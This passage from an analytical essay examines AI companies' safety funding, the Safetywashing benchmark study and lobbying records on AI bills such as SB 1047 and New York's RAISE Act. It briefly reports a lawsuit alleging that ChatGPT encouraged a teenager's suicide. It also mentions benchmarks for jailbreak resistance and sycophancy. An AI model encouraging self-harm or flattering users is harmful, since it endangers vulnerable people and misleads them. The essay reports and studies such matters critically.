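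OpenAI also withheld its records of how people use ChatGPT, which Matias and Epps consider the most useful thing it could have offered. They acknowledge that the records are sensitive but argue that a well-designed programme could protect privacy. A researcher with safe access to the records could probably learn more with $100,000 than one without access could with several times as much.

The company's later programmes have better terms in some respects. *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (OpenAI, 2026) sets a maximum award of $1 million, more than the median federal grant. Reviewers are supposed to consider whether a project can produce trustworthy findings even if they are unfavourable to AI companies. However, OpenAI may favour research involving ChatGPT. It requires an interim update and a final report but not publication, so if a grantee found harm and never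 published it, OpenAI might be the only reader. Applicants must also show they can recruit their own participants, and the company does not offer them usage records.

The publication terms for the children's safety network are stronger. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026), the research teams keep control of their conclusions, and the findings will be published even if they are negative or inconclusive.

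The last check is what else was happening when the company made the announcement. A week before the mental health grants, OpenAI's lawyers had argued in court that the company was not to blame for the death of a California teenager whom ChatGPT had allegedly encouraged to kill himself. As with the Safety Fellowship, the timing is only weak evidence of motive, but it shows that by December 2025 OpenAI knew families blamed its product for deaths, and it chose to spend no more than $2 million on this programme.

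### What to divide by

A sum is hard to judge without something to compare it with. The best figures for OpenAI come from *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). Ed Zitron is a harsh critic of the AI industry, but he took the figures from audited accounts, and the Financial Times verified them. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, up from $7.81 billion in 2024. The $2 million was about 0.01% of the 2025 figure, or about 55 minutes of research and development spending.

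Matias and Epps suggest that AI companies give 3% to 5% of their research budgets to independent safety science. They take the idea from Alondra Nelson, who borrowed it from the Human Genome Project. The project set aside that share of its research budget for independent work on ethical, legal and social questions. For OpenAI in 2025, that would have been between $575 million and $959 million, or roughly 290 to 480 times the mental health grants.

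Those numbers are so large partly because they are percentages of all OpenAI's research and development spending. More than half of that spending, $10.59 billion, went to Microsoft, and Zitron thinks this was mostly for the computing used to train models. Without it, 3% to 5% would be $258 million to $430 million. Independent researchers probably couldn't spend even that much well in the first year. But the comparison is damaging even if the proposal isn't exactly right, because the lowest of these figures is still nearly 130 times what OpenAI offered.

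| OpenAI in 2025 | Amount | $2 million as a share | What the comparison hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $19.18 billion | 0.010% | Much of it is the cost of computing |
| The same, without payments to Microsoft | $8.59 billion | 0.023% | Some of those payments may not be for computing |
| Revenue | $13.07 billion | 0.015% | The company spent far more than it earned |
| Sales and marketing | $5.73 billion | 0.035% | The grants may also be good publicity |

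Capital spending is a natural denominator for safety spending at Google or Meta, which build their own data centres, but it makes any safety programme look tiny because the same buildings serve search, advertising and customers. It works less well for OpenAI, which rents much of its computing and paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025.

A company's lobbying budget can understate how much it cares about politics, because lobbying is cheap. A company that spends $3 million on lobbyists and $6 million on grants seems to care twice as much about safety as about politics, even if the lobbyists are protecting billions in revenue. Comparing lobbying with grants also misses what trade associations and executives spend. Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, more than all of OpenAI's listed pledges combined, but the comparison leaves it out because it was their own money.

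All of these shares also leave out the company's own safety staff. The accounts Zitron reported have a single line for research and development and none for safety, so outsiders cannot work out how much OpenAI spends on safety in-house. Dividing outside grants by the research budget shows only how much a company pays people it doesn't employ, relative to its research spending. This is useful because those people are freer to publish bad news, but a critic should not present it as the company's total safety effort.

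OpenAI's spending has grown since then. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reported an estimate that the company would use up $45 billion in cash that year. Its total spending would be higher, because the estimate subtracts revenue. The company's 2026 pledges in the first table come to about $16 million, less than 0.04% of the estimated cash burn.

### Money that companies pool

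Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its AI Safety Fund, created in late 2023, has just over $10 million, according to the forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Philanthropists gave some of that, but even if the four companies had split the full amount equally, each would have given about $2.5 million. The whole fund equals less than five hours of OpenAI's 2025 research and development spending.

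The fund is competitive, and its latest round drew more than 100 proposals. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, managed it at first. Anyone assessing the fund should find out who chooses the grantees now, because a fund run by its donors is less independent than one run by an outsider.

OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project compares well on this point. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the project, which funds research on keeping advanced AI under human control. Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reported that OpenAI's contribution brought the total to more than £27 million, about a fifth of it from OpenAI. The first round funded 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI has no say in which projects receive funding.

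This money also passes the test for relabelling. According to OpenAI's announcement, experts had already reviewed a large pool of proposals, so the extra money lets the institute support teams that it would otherwise have turned down. The sum is small for OpenAI, equal to about three and a half hours of its research and development spending. But an insincere company would have less reason to choose this arrangement, because the company gets some credit for the research and no control over it.

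### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has promised far more than the company has. By December 2025 it had committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", its name for reducing the risks of AI, but had not said how quickly it would spend the money (Euronews, 2025). In early 2026 its chair, Taylor, forecast in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year, including the first of the $25 billion.

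Later in the year Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the programme, announced in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. The $130 million and a $50 million fund for community groups are both part of the $1 billion, so adding up the headline figures would count some of the money two or three times.

The OpenAI Foundation's community grants are easy to confuse with safety funding, but they are not for research on whether AI is safe. The foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* records that the fund gave $40.5 million to 208 community organisations in December 2025 and another $9.5 million later. In October 2026 it gave $50 million more to 163 nonprofits. One of them, the Nashville Jazz Workshop, plans to make its concert archive searchable, according to the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).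 These may be excellent grants, and the recipients can spend the money as they like.

The Foundation awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, according to a tax filing that The New York Times obtained. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the newspaper's report. Since the first round of community grants came to $40.5 million, almost nothing can have gone to safety research. In fairness, the Foundation only got its large stake in the company when OpenAI restructured in October 2025.

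The Foundation has moved faster since then. According to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news report from December 2026, it had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, in line with Taylor's forecast.

The amount for safety research in the strict sense is still unclear. Zaremba's programme covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people and the safety of the models themselves. An even split of the $130 million is only a guess, but it would give model safety about $33 million, nearly twice the total on the company's own list.

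Nearly all of the Foundation's $167 billion consists of OpenAI shares and rights to shares, so its wealth rises and falls with the company's value. A grantee who discovered something very damaging about ChatGPT would make the funder poorer. Independent philanthropy has a milder version of this problem. Stan reports that the next wave of safety funding is waiting for AI companies to list on the stock market.

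### A promise of computing power

Some pledges are in computing power, which safety researchers often need more than cash. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. The same month, Fortune cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team, most of them anonymous, who said that it had never come close to getting 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for processors.

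The promise would have been hard to enforce even if everyone had meant it. It covered a fifth of the computing OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, which would have become a smaller share of the company's total every year. OpenAI's research and development spending more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. OpenAI also did not specify whether the team would get a fifth of the machines continuously or a fixed quantity of computing to use over four years, and it published no figures that outsiders could check. A pledge like this is worth much more if the company reports the processor hours every quarter and lets an auditor see the records.

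### Whether it is safety research at all

Funding that reaches researchers promptly and on generous terms can still pay for work that makes AI more capable but no safer. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues test for this by comparing models' capability with their scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks.

They began by giving each model a single score for capability. They took 26 chat models and their results on 12 general tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put the results in a table *B* with a row for each model and a column for each test. After rescaling every column to the same average and spread, they looked for the weighted mix of tests on which the models differed most. Statisticians call this the first principal component, or PC₁. A model's capability score is its row of results combined with those weights:

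capability score of model *i* = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models, so it is a fair summary of each model's capability. The highest listed score is 4.85, for Mixtral 8x22B, and the lowest is −7.56, for a very small Qwen model.

Next they ran the same models on each safety benchmark, reversing the scale where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model. They then ranked the models by capability and by safety and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the more capable model is always the safer one on that benchmark, and −100% means it is always the less safe one. They treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%.

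| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
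| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks were closely tied to capability. A company can improve its results on the first four in the table by training a bigger model, without doing any safety work. Results on the last two get worse as the model becomes more capable. Two companies with the same model could therefore give opposite impressions of its safety by publishing accurate results from different rows. It is sensible to ask for the results of every safety benchmark a company ran, and to be suspicious of a list made up mostly of those that improve with capability alone.

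Ren and colleagues found a real example in BBQ, a two-part test of social bias. One part leaves out the information needed to answer each question, so a biased model will tend to fall back on a stereotype. The other part supplies the information and mainly tests reading. Scores on the reading part correlate with capability at 76.8%, and the BBQ paper presented them only as a comparison for the ambiguous questions, but Google DeepMind reported them as a safety result.

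The Brier score shows how the confusion can arise without bad faith. Researchers often use it to measure calibration. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives 70% confidence. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence, while another is right 90% of the time and always gives 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4) and the second has 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1). The second model scores better only because it is more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure that isolates calibration error had only 20.1%.

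A low correlation with capabilities doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues point out, since a meaningless test would also have one. A high correlation doesn't make the property a benchmark measures unimportant, but it suggests that the property will probably improve as models grow, so safety researchers may do more good elsewhere. The correlations also come from comparing different models, so if a team uses a new technique to raise one model's TruthfulQA score without changing its capabilities, the improvement may be real.

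The sample is also small and old. It ranges from tiny models to fairly large ones of 2024, and over such a wide range almost any two abilities will rise together. The best models of 2026 are much closer in ability, so the correlations among them could be weaker. Ren and colleagues released their code, so a critic who wants to use these figures against a current model can rerun the test. The study also covers only areas with established benchmarks, which excludes much of the work that safety grants pay for, such as research on what happens inside a model.

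When assessing a grant or fellowship, it helps to ask whether the funder has a way to tell safety research from general research. Ren and colleagues note that researchers have an incentive to describe ordinary capability work as safety work when they apply for safety money, and that people tend to accept anything a safety team publishes as safety research. A fund makes such relabelling harder if it asks applicants what their work would improve besides capability.

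### What companies leave unstudied

Safety research can avoid questions that would embarrass its funder. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Of 9,439 papers on generative AI, 1,178 were about safety and reliability, or about one in eight. After adjusting for shared authorship, safety papers made up 16% of the companies' output and 12% of the universities'.

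The companies mostly studied models before release. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for risks that arise when products are in use, including those related to medical and financial applications, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and factual errors. Only 4% of company papers covered these risks. The companies published the equivalent of 8 papers on misinformation, against 53 from the universities. They published 6 on behavioural risks such as persuasion and sycophancy, but none dealt with addiction or with users forming relationships with chatbots, the subject of several lawsuits.

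This gap is serious, but it looks less like a corporate scheme when companies are compared with universities. Only 6% of the university papers covered these risks either, and just 16 were on behaviour. That is about as small a share as the companies' was, since the universities published more than twice as many papers overall. Companies did relatively better on factual accuracy, with 24 papers to the universities' 28, probably because customers complain when a chatbot makes things up.

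Strauss and colleagues blame the universities' poor showing partly on a lack of access to data. Companies hold the logs of what users ask and how the models respond, and those logs can also be evidence in a lawsuit. Strauss and colleagues propose that approved academics get limited samples, accredited auditors get more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators keep the power to demand the rest, with legal protection for companies that take part. A company that wanted outsiders to study its products could start a version of this without waiting for a law, so it is fair to criticise one that gives a generous-looking grant but no such access.

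Strauss and colleagues sorted the papers with an AI model and searched for the risks by keyword, so they will have missed studies that used other words. They left out system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, and could not see unpublished work. Their count stops in March 2025, before most of the grants described above.

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers on making models safe before release and asked who benefits from the research. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published the papers between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, covered using human feedback to train models. Researchers first developed that technique for safety, but it also makes chatbots more helpful and therefore easier to sell. Ren and colleagues found that scores on benchmarks based on human preferences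 correlate with capability, at 62% for Chatbot Arena and 79% for MT-Bench. So the companies published most on the kind of safety research that is hardest to distinguish from improving the product.

The next largest group, at 24% of the papers, was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a model is doing internally and had a less obvious payoff for customers. None of the papers covered how to control AI systems that their developers don't trust, or the risks of AI systems interacting with each other. Delaney and colleagues expected the second topic to stay neglected without outside money, because companies have little commercial reason to pursue it.

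The topics a company funds are some evidence of what its safety programme is for. Research that improves its product may well make people safer too, but any sensible business would pay for it. Paying outsiders to study something that could only cost the company money, and giving them the data to do it, is much harder to explain as publicity.

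## Reading a company's record on binding rules

A position record is a dated list of what a company, its trade groups and its executives said about and spent on each bill. Most of the material is in public files, so anyone can compile one in a few days.

Every entry needs the date, the version of the bill, the company's objection and the amendments it wanted. The amendments are usually the most revealing because they show what the company would accept.

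### Where to find the positions

The legislature's own files are the best place to start. In California, committee staff write an analysis of a bill before each hearing and identify which version they used. For SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the most powerful AI models, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed the version of 5 June "as proposed to be amended", so the text was about to change. The state Senate had already passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1.

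Companies can also register a formal position on a bill, but the labels need careful reading. On SB 1047, Google registered "Oppose Unless Amended", Anthropic "Support If Amended" and Meta "Concerns". Google's and Anthropic's labels could go with the same list of demands, because they differ only in what the company promises to do if its demands are met. Meta's label sounds the mildest, but the company lobbied against the bill, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025).

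A company's letter to a governor shows what it thought of a bill's final text, because the governor can only sign or veto it by then. Its replies to government consultations show what it wants when it isn't responding to a specific bill. In its March 2025 reply on President Trump's AI action plan, OpenAI asked the federal government to preempt state laws that risked "bogging down innovation". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) counted more than 781 AI bills pending in the states at the time.

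Lobbying disclosures usually show which bills a company worked on and how much it spent, but not which side it took. They can reveal lobbying that the company never mentioned in public. Leaked drafts show what a company asks for in private. When Anthropic's draft federal bill reached the press in October 2026, Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the leading bill in Congress. But a draft may be an opening bid, so the entry should label it as a draft.

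The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, has published a company-by-company record of this kind. It is a useful model, and it also shows how much the entries depend on who writes them. Its entry for OpenAI on SB 53, California's 2025 frontier law, is "No public stance". A few lines later, it quotes a letter in which OpenAI urged Governor Gavin Newsom to align California with federal and global frameworks instead of adding the state's own requirements. Constantin describes SB 53 as a law that OpenAI opposed. Both descriptions are defensible, which is a good reason to record the company's own words before labeling its stance.

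### A ladder of demands

A company that says it supports regulation has said very little until it specifies what the rules would require. Requirements for frontier developers fall roughly into five kinds, from least to most intrusive.

| The rule demands that the company | What the company loses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Little, if it already publishes one | California's and New York's laws |
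| Report serious incidents | Control over when bad news comes out | California's and New York's laws |
| Submit to an outside audit | The right to mark its own work | Illinois's SB 315, from 2028 |
| Pay for harm it causes | Money, after the event | SB 1047, which let the attorney general sue |
| Wait for, or obey, a government decision on release | Control over its own products | The congressional bills of December 2026 |

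A company can consistently support weaker rules, such as transparency requirements, while opposing stricter ones, such as licensing. It may sincerely think that only the weaker rules are worth the burden. Supporting a requirement to publish a safety plan therefore does not amount to supporting regulation in general.

The rungs describe the kind of demand but not its strength, so the details still matter. A government that may block a model only when it can prove imminent catastrophe has less power over a company than the phrase "power to block" suggests. Penalties can also be weaker than they sound. A federal draft of June 2026 would have fined developers up to $1 million a day, but each day's maximum fine equals about 27 minutes of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025.

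Existing law is the baseline for judging a company's stance on a bill. Victims can already sue companies for many kinds of harm, so a bill that removes liability would bind a company less than current law does, even if it also made the company publish a plan.

By December 2026 Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, and all three reach the top rung. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

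| Bill | Who would test the models | How the government could stop one | What else sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | By blocking a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | By withholding the approval that every advanced model would need before release | A full licensing system |
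| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | By blocking a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Liability for unintended actions that models take against third parties |

The SAFE AI Act also goes beyond the ladder, because it would let a federal testing body limit how fast a company's models gain capability. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. Its weak point is that most measures other than emergency orders, which would be available almost at once, would take 18 months.

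Endorsing one of these bills would be stronger evidence of sincerity than endorsing a transparency law, but while the bills look unlikely to pass, the difference is smaller than the ladder suggests. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) described passage as difficult even after the Democrats take control of Congress in January, because Trump dislikes anything that might hinder the industry.

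Supporting a government power in principle counts for even less. On 30 November Amodei published an outline of possible legislation that included government authority to block unsafe models. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban superintelligent AI, replied, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A record of a company's positions should list principles and positions on numbered bills in separate columns.

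### How people misread a record

The most common error is to mix up versions of a bill, which is easy to do with the FRONTIER Act. It grew out of a draft that Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released on 4 June 2026, which combined safety duties with a three-year preemption of some state laws. The two introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists four more sponsors from both parties. By December Trahan had a revised version that does not preempt stronger state laws, and Obernolte's name was not on it.

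On 15 July OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called the two representatives' work "a productive step forward" (Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). He wrote that eight days before they introduced the bill, so he was praising the June draft, which included preemption. The quote is not evidence that he supports Trahan's December bill.

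Supporters also change their positions between versions of a bill. Several groups withdrew their support for SB 243, a California bill on AI companion chatbots, after legislators cut back its protections, as Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* reported. A list of supporters from before the changes would still include those groups.

Readers can also mistake support that comes after a bill passes, or when it is about to pass, for support from the beginning. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both backed Illinois's SB 315 "throughout its process". But in May, with the legislative session nearly over, Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026) reported that OpenAI had endorsed the bill only the week before.

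Companies themselves encourage readers to mistake involvement in a law for support of it. In April 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson cited the company's "collaboration" with lawmakers in California and New York on their safety laws. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigned for those laws, told Politico that OpenAI had worked consistently to weaken California's and had got New York's watered down. Calvin is not neutral, since OpenAI subpoenaed him in 2025 over his work on the California law. But both accounts can be accurate, because a company can collaborate on a bill by helping to weaken it. Readers need the list of amendments OpenAI sought to tell whether it was trying to strengthen or weaken the laws.

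A company that takes no public position on a bill may still have opposed it through a trade association. The Future of Life Institute found no opposition to SB 53 in Google's own name, but TechNet, which represents Google, argued that the bill was too broad and that its disclosure rules could expose trade secrets. Meta opposed New York's bill through Tech:NYC, the AI Alliance and the Computer & Communications Industry Association.

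An association's letter doesn't prove what each member wants, since members disagree and some pay their dues for other reasons. The association's position therefore belongs on a separate line, with a note on whether the company ever distanced itself from it. A company that really disagrees can easily publish a sentence saying so.

### SB 1047

SB 1047 remains the most useful case because the companies had to take positions on a demanding bill while it could still have become law. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it for developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. Those developers would have had to test their models for dangers such as attacks on critical infrastructure or help with biological weapons, and the state attorney general could have sued them if the models caused harm.

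The record for August 2024, just before the bill reached the governor, looks like this.

| Date | Who | Which text | Objection | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some weeks before 21 August | Anthropic | Before the amendments of 15 August | Penalties where nobody had come to harm or imminent risk; a new state regulator | Deletions, in exchange for support |
| 21 August | Anthropic | After the amendments | Some parts still "concerning or ambiguous" | Took no formal side |
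| 21 August | OpenAI | After the amendments | A state was doing the federal government's job | Federal rules instead |
| 22 August | U.S. Chamber of Commerce | After the amendments | Premature, and duplicated federal work | A veto |

This list of Anthropic's demands comes from *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, published by the Center for AI Safety, whose affiliated fund co-sponsored the bill. Anthropic also wanted to delete a rule, not shown in the table, that would have made cloud providers check who was buying large amounts of computing. In terms of the ladder, its amendments would have removed much of the state's power to act before a disaster and kept the liability that follows one. Critics could fairly call that dilution, but the demands were specific enough for legislators to accept or refuse, and they accepted a good part of them.

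People often remember Anthropic's letter to Newsom as an endorsement of the amended bill. Anthropic (2024) described the bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original" and thought its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain of this. The Future of Life Institute calls that "cautious support", which is a little generous. Someone who thinks a bill is only slightly better than nothing may reasonably prefer to wait for a better one, and a governor looking for a reason to veto the bill could have found one in the same letter.

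OpenAI's letter, dated the same day, had "OPPOSE" in its heading. OpenAI (2024) stressed its support for federal regulation. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the bill could slow innovation and drive talent out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

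Wiener had a point, but a company can legitimately object to the level of government that is legislating without objecting to any clause. No amendment can satisfy that objection, however. Congress passed no frontier AI law in the next two years, and OpenAI's best-known request of 2025 was for federal preemption of state laws. The Future of Life Institute also records OpenAI arguing that outside evaluations and incident reporting would hinder innovation. By July 2026 Lehane was calling incident reports and independent audits essential. That may be a sincere change of mind after two years of rapid progress, though it came after three states had passed laws.

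Some former OpenAI staff didn't accept its reasons at the time. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reported that two former researchers had written to criticise the company's opposition to the bill and its approach to safety.

Google and Meta sent letters of concern to Wiener, and Meta warned that SB 1047 would make California unfavourable to AI development, according to a Reuters report that ThePrint carried. People outside the companies objected too. Nancy Pelosi, whose district is in San Francisco, called the bill well intentioned but ill informed. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, made the strongest technical objection in an interview with Myrow (2024) for *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI models*. He argued that a developer of a general-purpose technology can't know what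 it must do to prevent every misuse. A rule is hard to obey if it punishes developers for failing but doesn't define what counts as success, and anyone who dismisses all opposition to SB 1047 as self-interest has to address this objection.

Elon Musk supported SB 1047 in a post on X, comparing AI to any other product that poses a potential risk to the public. His company xAI trained models large enough for such rules to cover, so the bill could have burdened his own business. But the Future of Life Institute lists no public stance from xAI on the state bills that followed, and one post by a chief executive is a weaker commitment than a registered position. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, partly at the urging of OpenAI's lobbyists, according to Politico.

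The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that after the veto, the next frontier AI bills in California, New York and Michigan focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. Some of the companies' later support for state laws therefore came about because legislators had moved to positions the companies already held.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

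In Europe the companies mostly avoided opposing rules in public, so the record depends on lobbying documents and news reports. In 2022 and 2023, the dispute over the EU's AI Act, a binding law, was about whether it should regulate general-purpose models such as GPT-4 directly or only the products that businesses build with them.

OpenAI told EU officials that general-purpose models should not face strict duties unless someone adapted them for specific risky uses. Google also wanted the rules to apply to downstream applications, and Meta sought exemptions for open-source systems. The companies' case has some merit, since the same model can power a homework helper and a medical device, which carry different risks. But the firms downstream can't see how the model was trained, and they can't fix it if it is dangerous.

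OpenAI was also publicly calling for governments to license powerful frontier models in that period, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. In Brussels, it was asking for much lighter rules. These positions appear to contradict each other, though OpenAI could answer that it wanted licences for future models much more capable than GPT-4. That answer is consistent, but it means strict rules for products that didn't exist yet and light rules for the product OpenAI was selling.

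*The "ethics vs safety" fight misses the real enemy*, a 2024 opinion piece in Transformer, indicates the scale of the lobbying. It cites research by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which found that industry and trade associations took part in two-thirds of the AI meetings that members of the European Parliament held in 2023. It also repeats a report that Google proposed copying a phrase from its own ethics guidelines into EU recommendations. If true, this directly links a company's voluntary principles to a public rule, but the report had been relayed through several sources.

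After the Act became law, the EU produced a code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can sign to help show they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Signing is weak evidence that a company supports the Act. The Act binds Meta, which refused to sign, as much as it binds the signatories. Signing makes it easier to show compliance, so even a company that had fought the Act could sign for purely practical reasons. The lobbying from 2022 and 2023 is better evidence of all these companies' attitudes to the binding rules.

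### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill aimed to stop frontier models from contributing to disasters that kill or injure more than 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio championed it, according to *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters* (2025).

The Future of Life Institute has no entry for OpenAI or Anthropic on this bill, but both companies got involved. Jack Clark, who leads Anthropic's policy work, criticised it in public. OpenAI tried to sway Governor Kathy Hochul, who had to decide whether to sign it, and Lehane told Politico that governors were "incredibly important" because bills end up on their desks. The trade groups argued that the bill was too broad and might conflict with federal policy.

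Hochul signed a version close to California's law at the end of the year. Calvin attributes that to pressure from OpenAI. Lehane doesn't really dispute the influence, only the motive. He said both governors worried that a strict law would hurt their states' share of the AI economy. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one company had engineered his decisions, and Hochul's office did not comment.

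Of the signed laws, New York's has no whistleblower provisions (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). But a critic can blame a company for a change only if the record shows that the company asked for it, and the two companies' private conversations with Albany left little public evidence. Meanwhile, the super PAC that Greg Brockman helps fund has spent well over $1 million against the bill's lead sponsor, who ran for Congress.

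### The fight over preemption

Whenever a state bill looked likely to pass, the companies shifted to arguing about who should legislate. OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted the federal government to override the states. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and tried to attach it to the annual budget package. Senate rules limit what such a package can contain, so the Commerce Committee rewrote the proposal to make federal broadband money conditional on a state's compliance, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that June.

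The Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject a proposal to preempt state AI laws. Supporters then tried and failed to add a preemption clause to the annual defence bill. Wiener told The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* that the idea was like "Night of the Living Dead" because it kept coming back. In December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department and other agencies to challenge "onerous" state laws and asked the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes opposition from both parties, including from Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis.

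Companies consistently argued against a patchwork of state laws, though in 2025 hardly any state had a frontier AI law that could conflict with another's. A moratorium on state laws without a federal rule to replace them would also have blocked state rules of every strength, including those the companies said they supported.

Anthropic opposed the moratorium and later said that the federal level is the best place for frontier safety rules. The Future of Life Institute sees this as a change of position. That reading seems too harsh, because Anthropic backed SB 53 in the same statement.

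The June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have made the largest developers publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and undergo audits twice a year (Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In return, states would have lost the power to regulate how companies build models. This ban would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. States would have kept their rules on how people use AI, along with general privacy, consumer and civil rights law (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

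Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized the bargain, saying in a statement carried by ArcaMax that it turned the current floor on state legislation into a ceiling. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed the preemption.

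Carson's objection is strong because the field moves so fast. Audits twice a year would have improved on anything in force in June 2026, but three years is a long time to stop states from setting stricter rules, and nobody in 2023 would have written a good rule for 2026. Still, a national audit rule would cover developers whatever state legislatures chose to do. Recording both support for this bargain and support for the moratorium as "supports preemption" hides the difference between them.

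OpenAI has also found a way to get uniform rules without Congress, which Lehane calls "reverse federalism." The plan is to persuade the big states to pass matching laws until they add up to a national standard. He told Politico that he took the idea from data privacy, where lobbyists had secured nearly identical state laws. Privacy advocates widely regarded those laws as gifts to the industry, particularly because they prevented people from suing. In his July essay, he warned states against "policy creep" beyond his list of essentials, which covers published frameworks, incident reports and audits but not liability to victims.

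### Illinois

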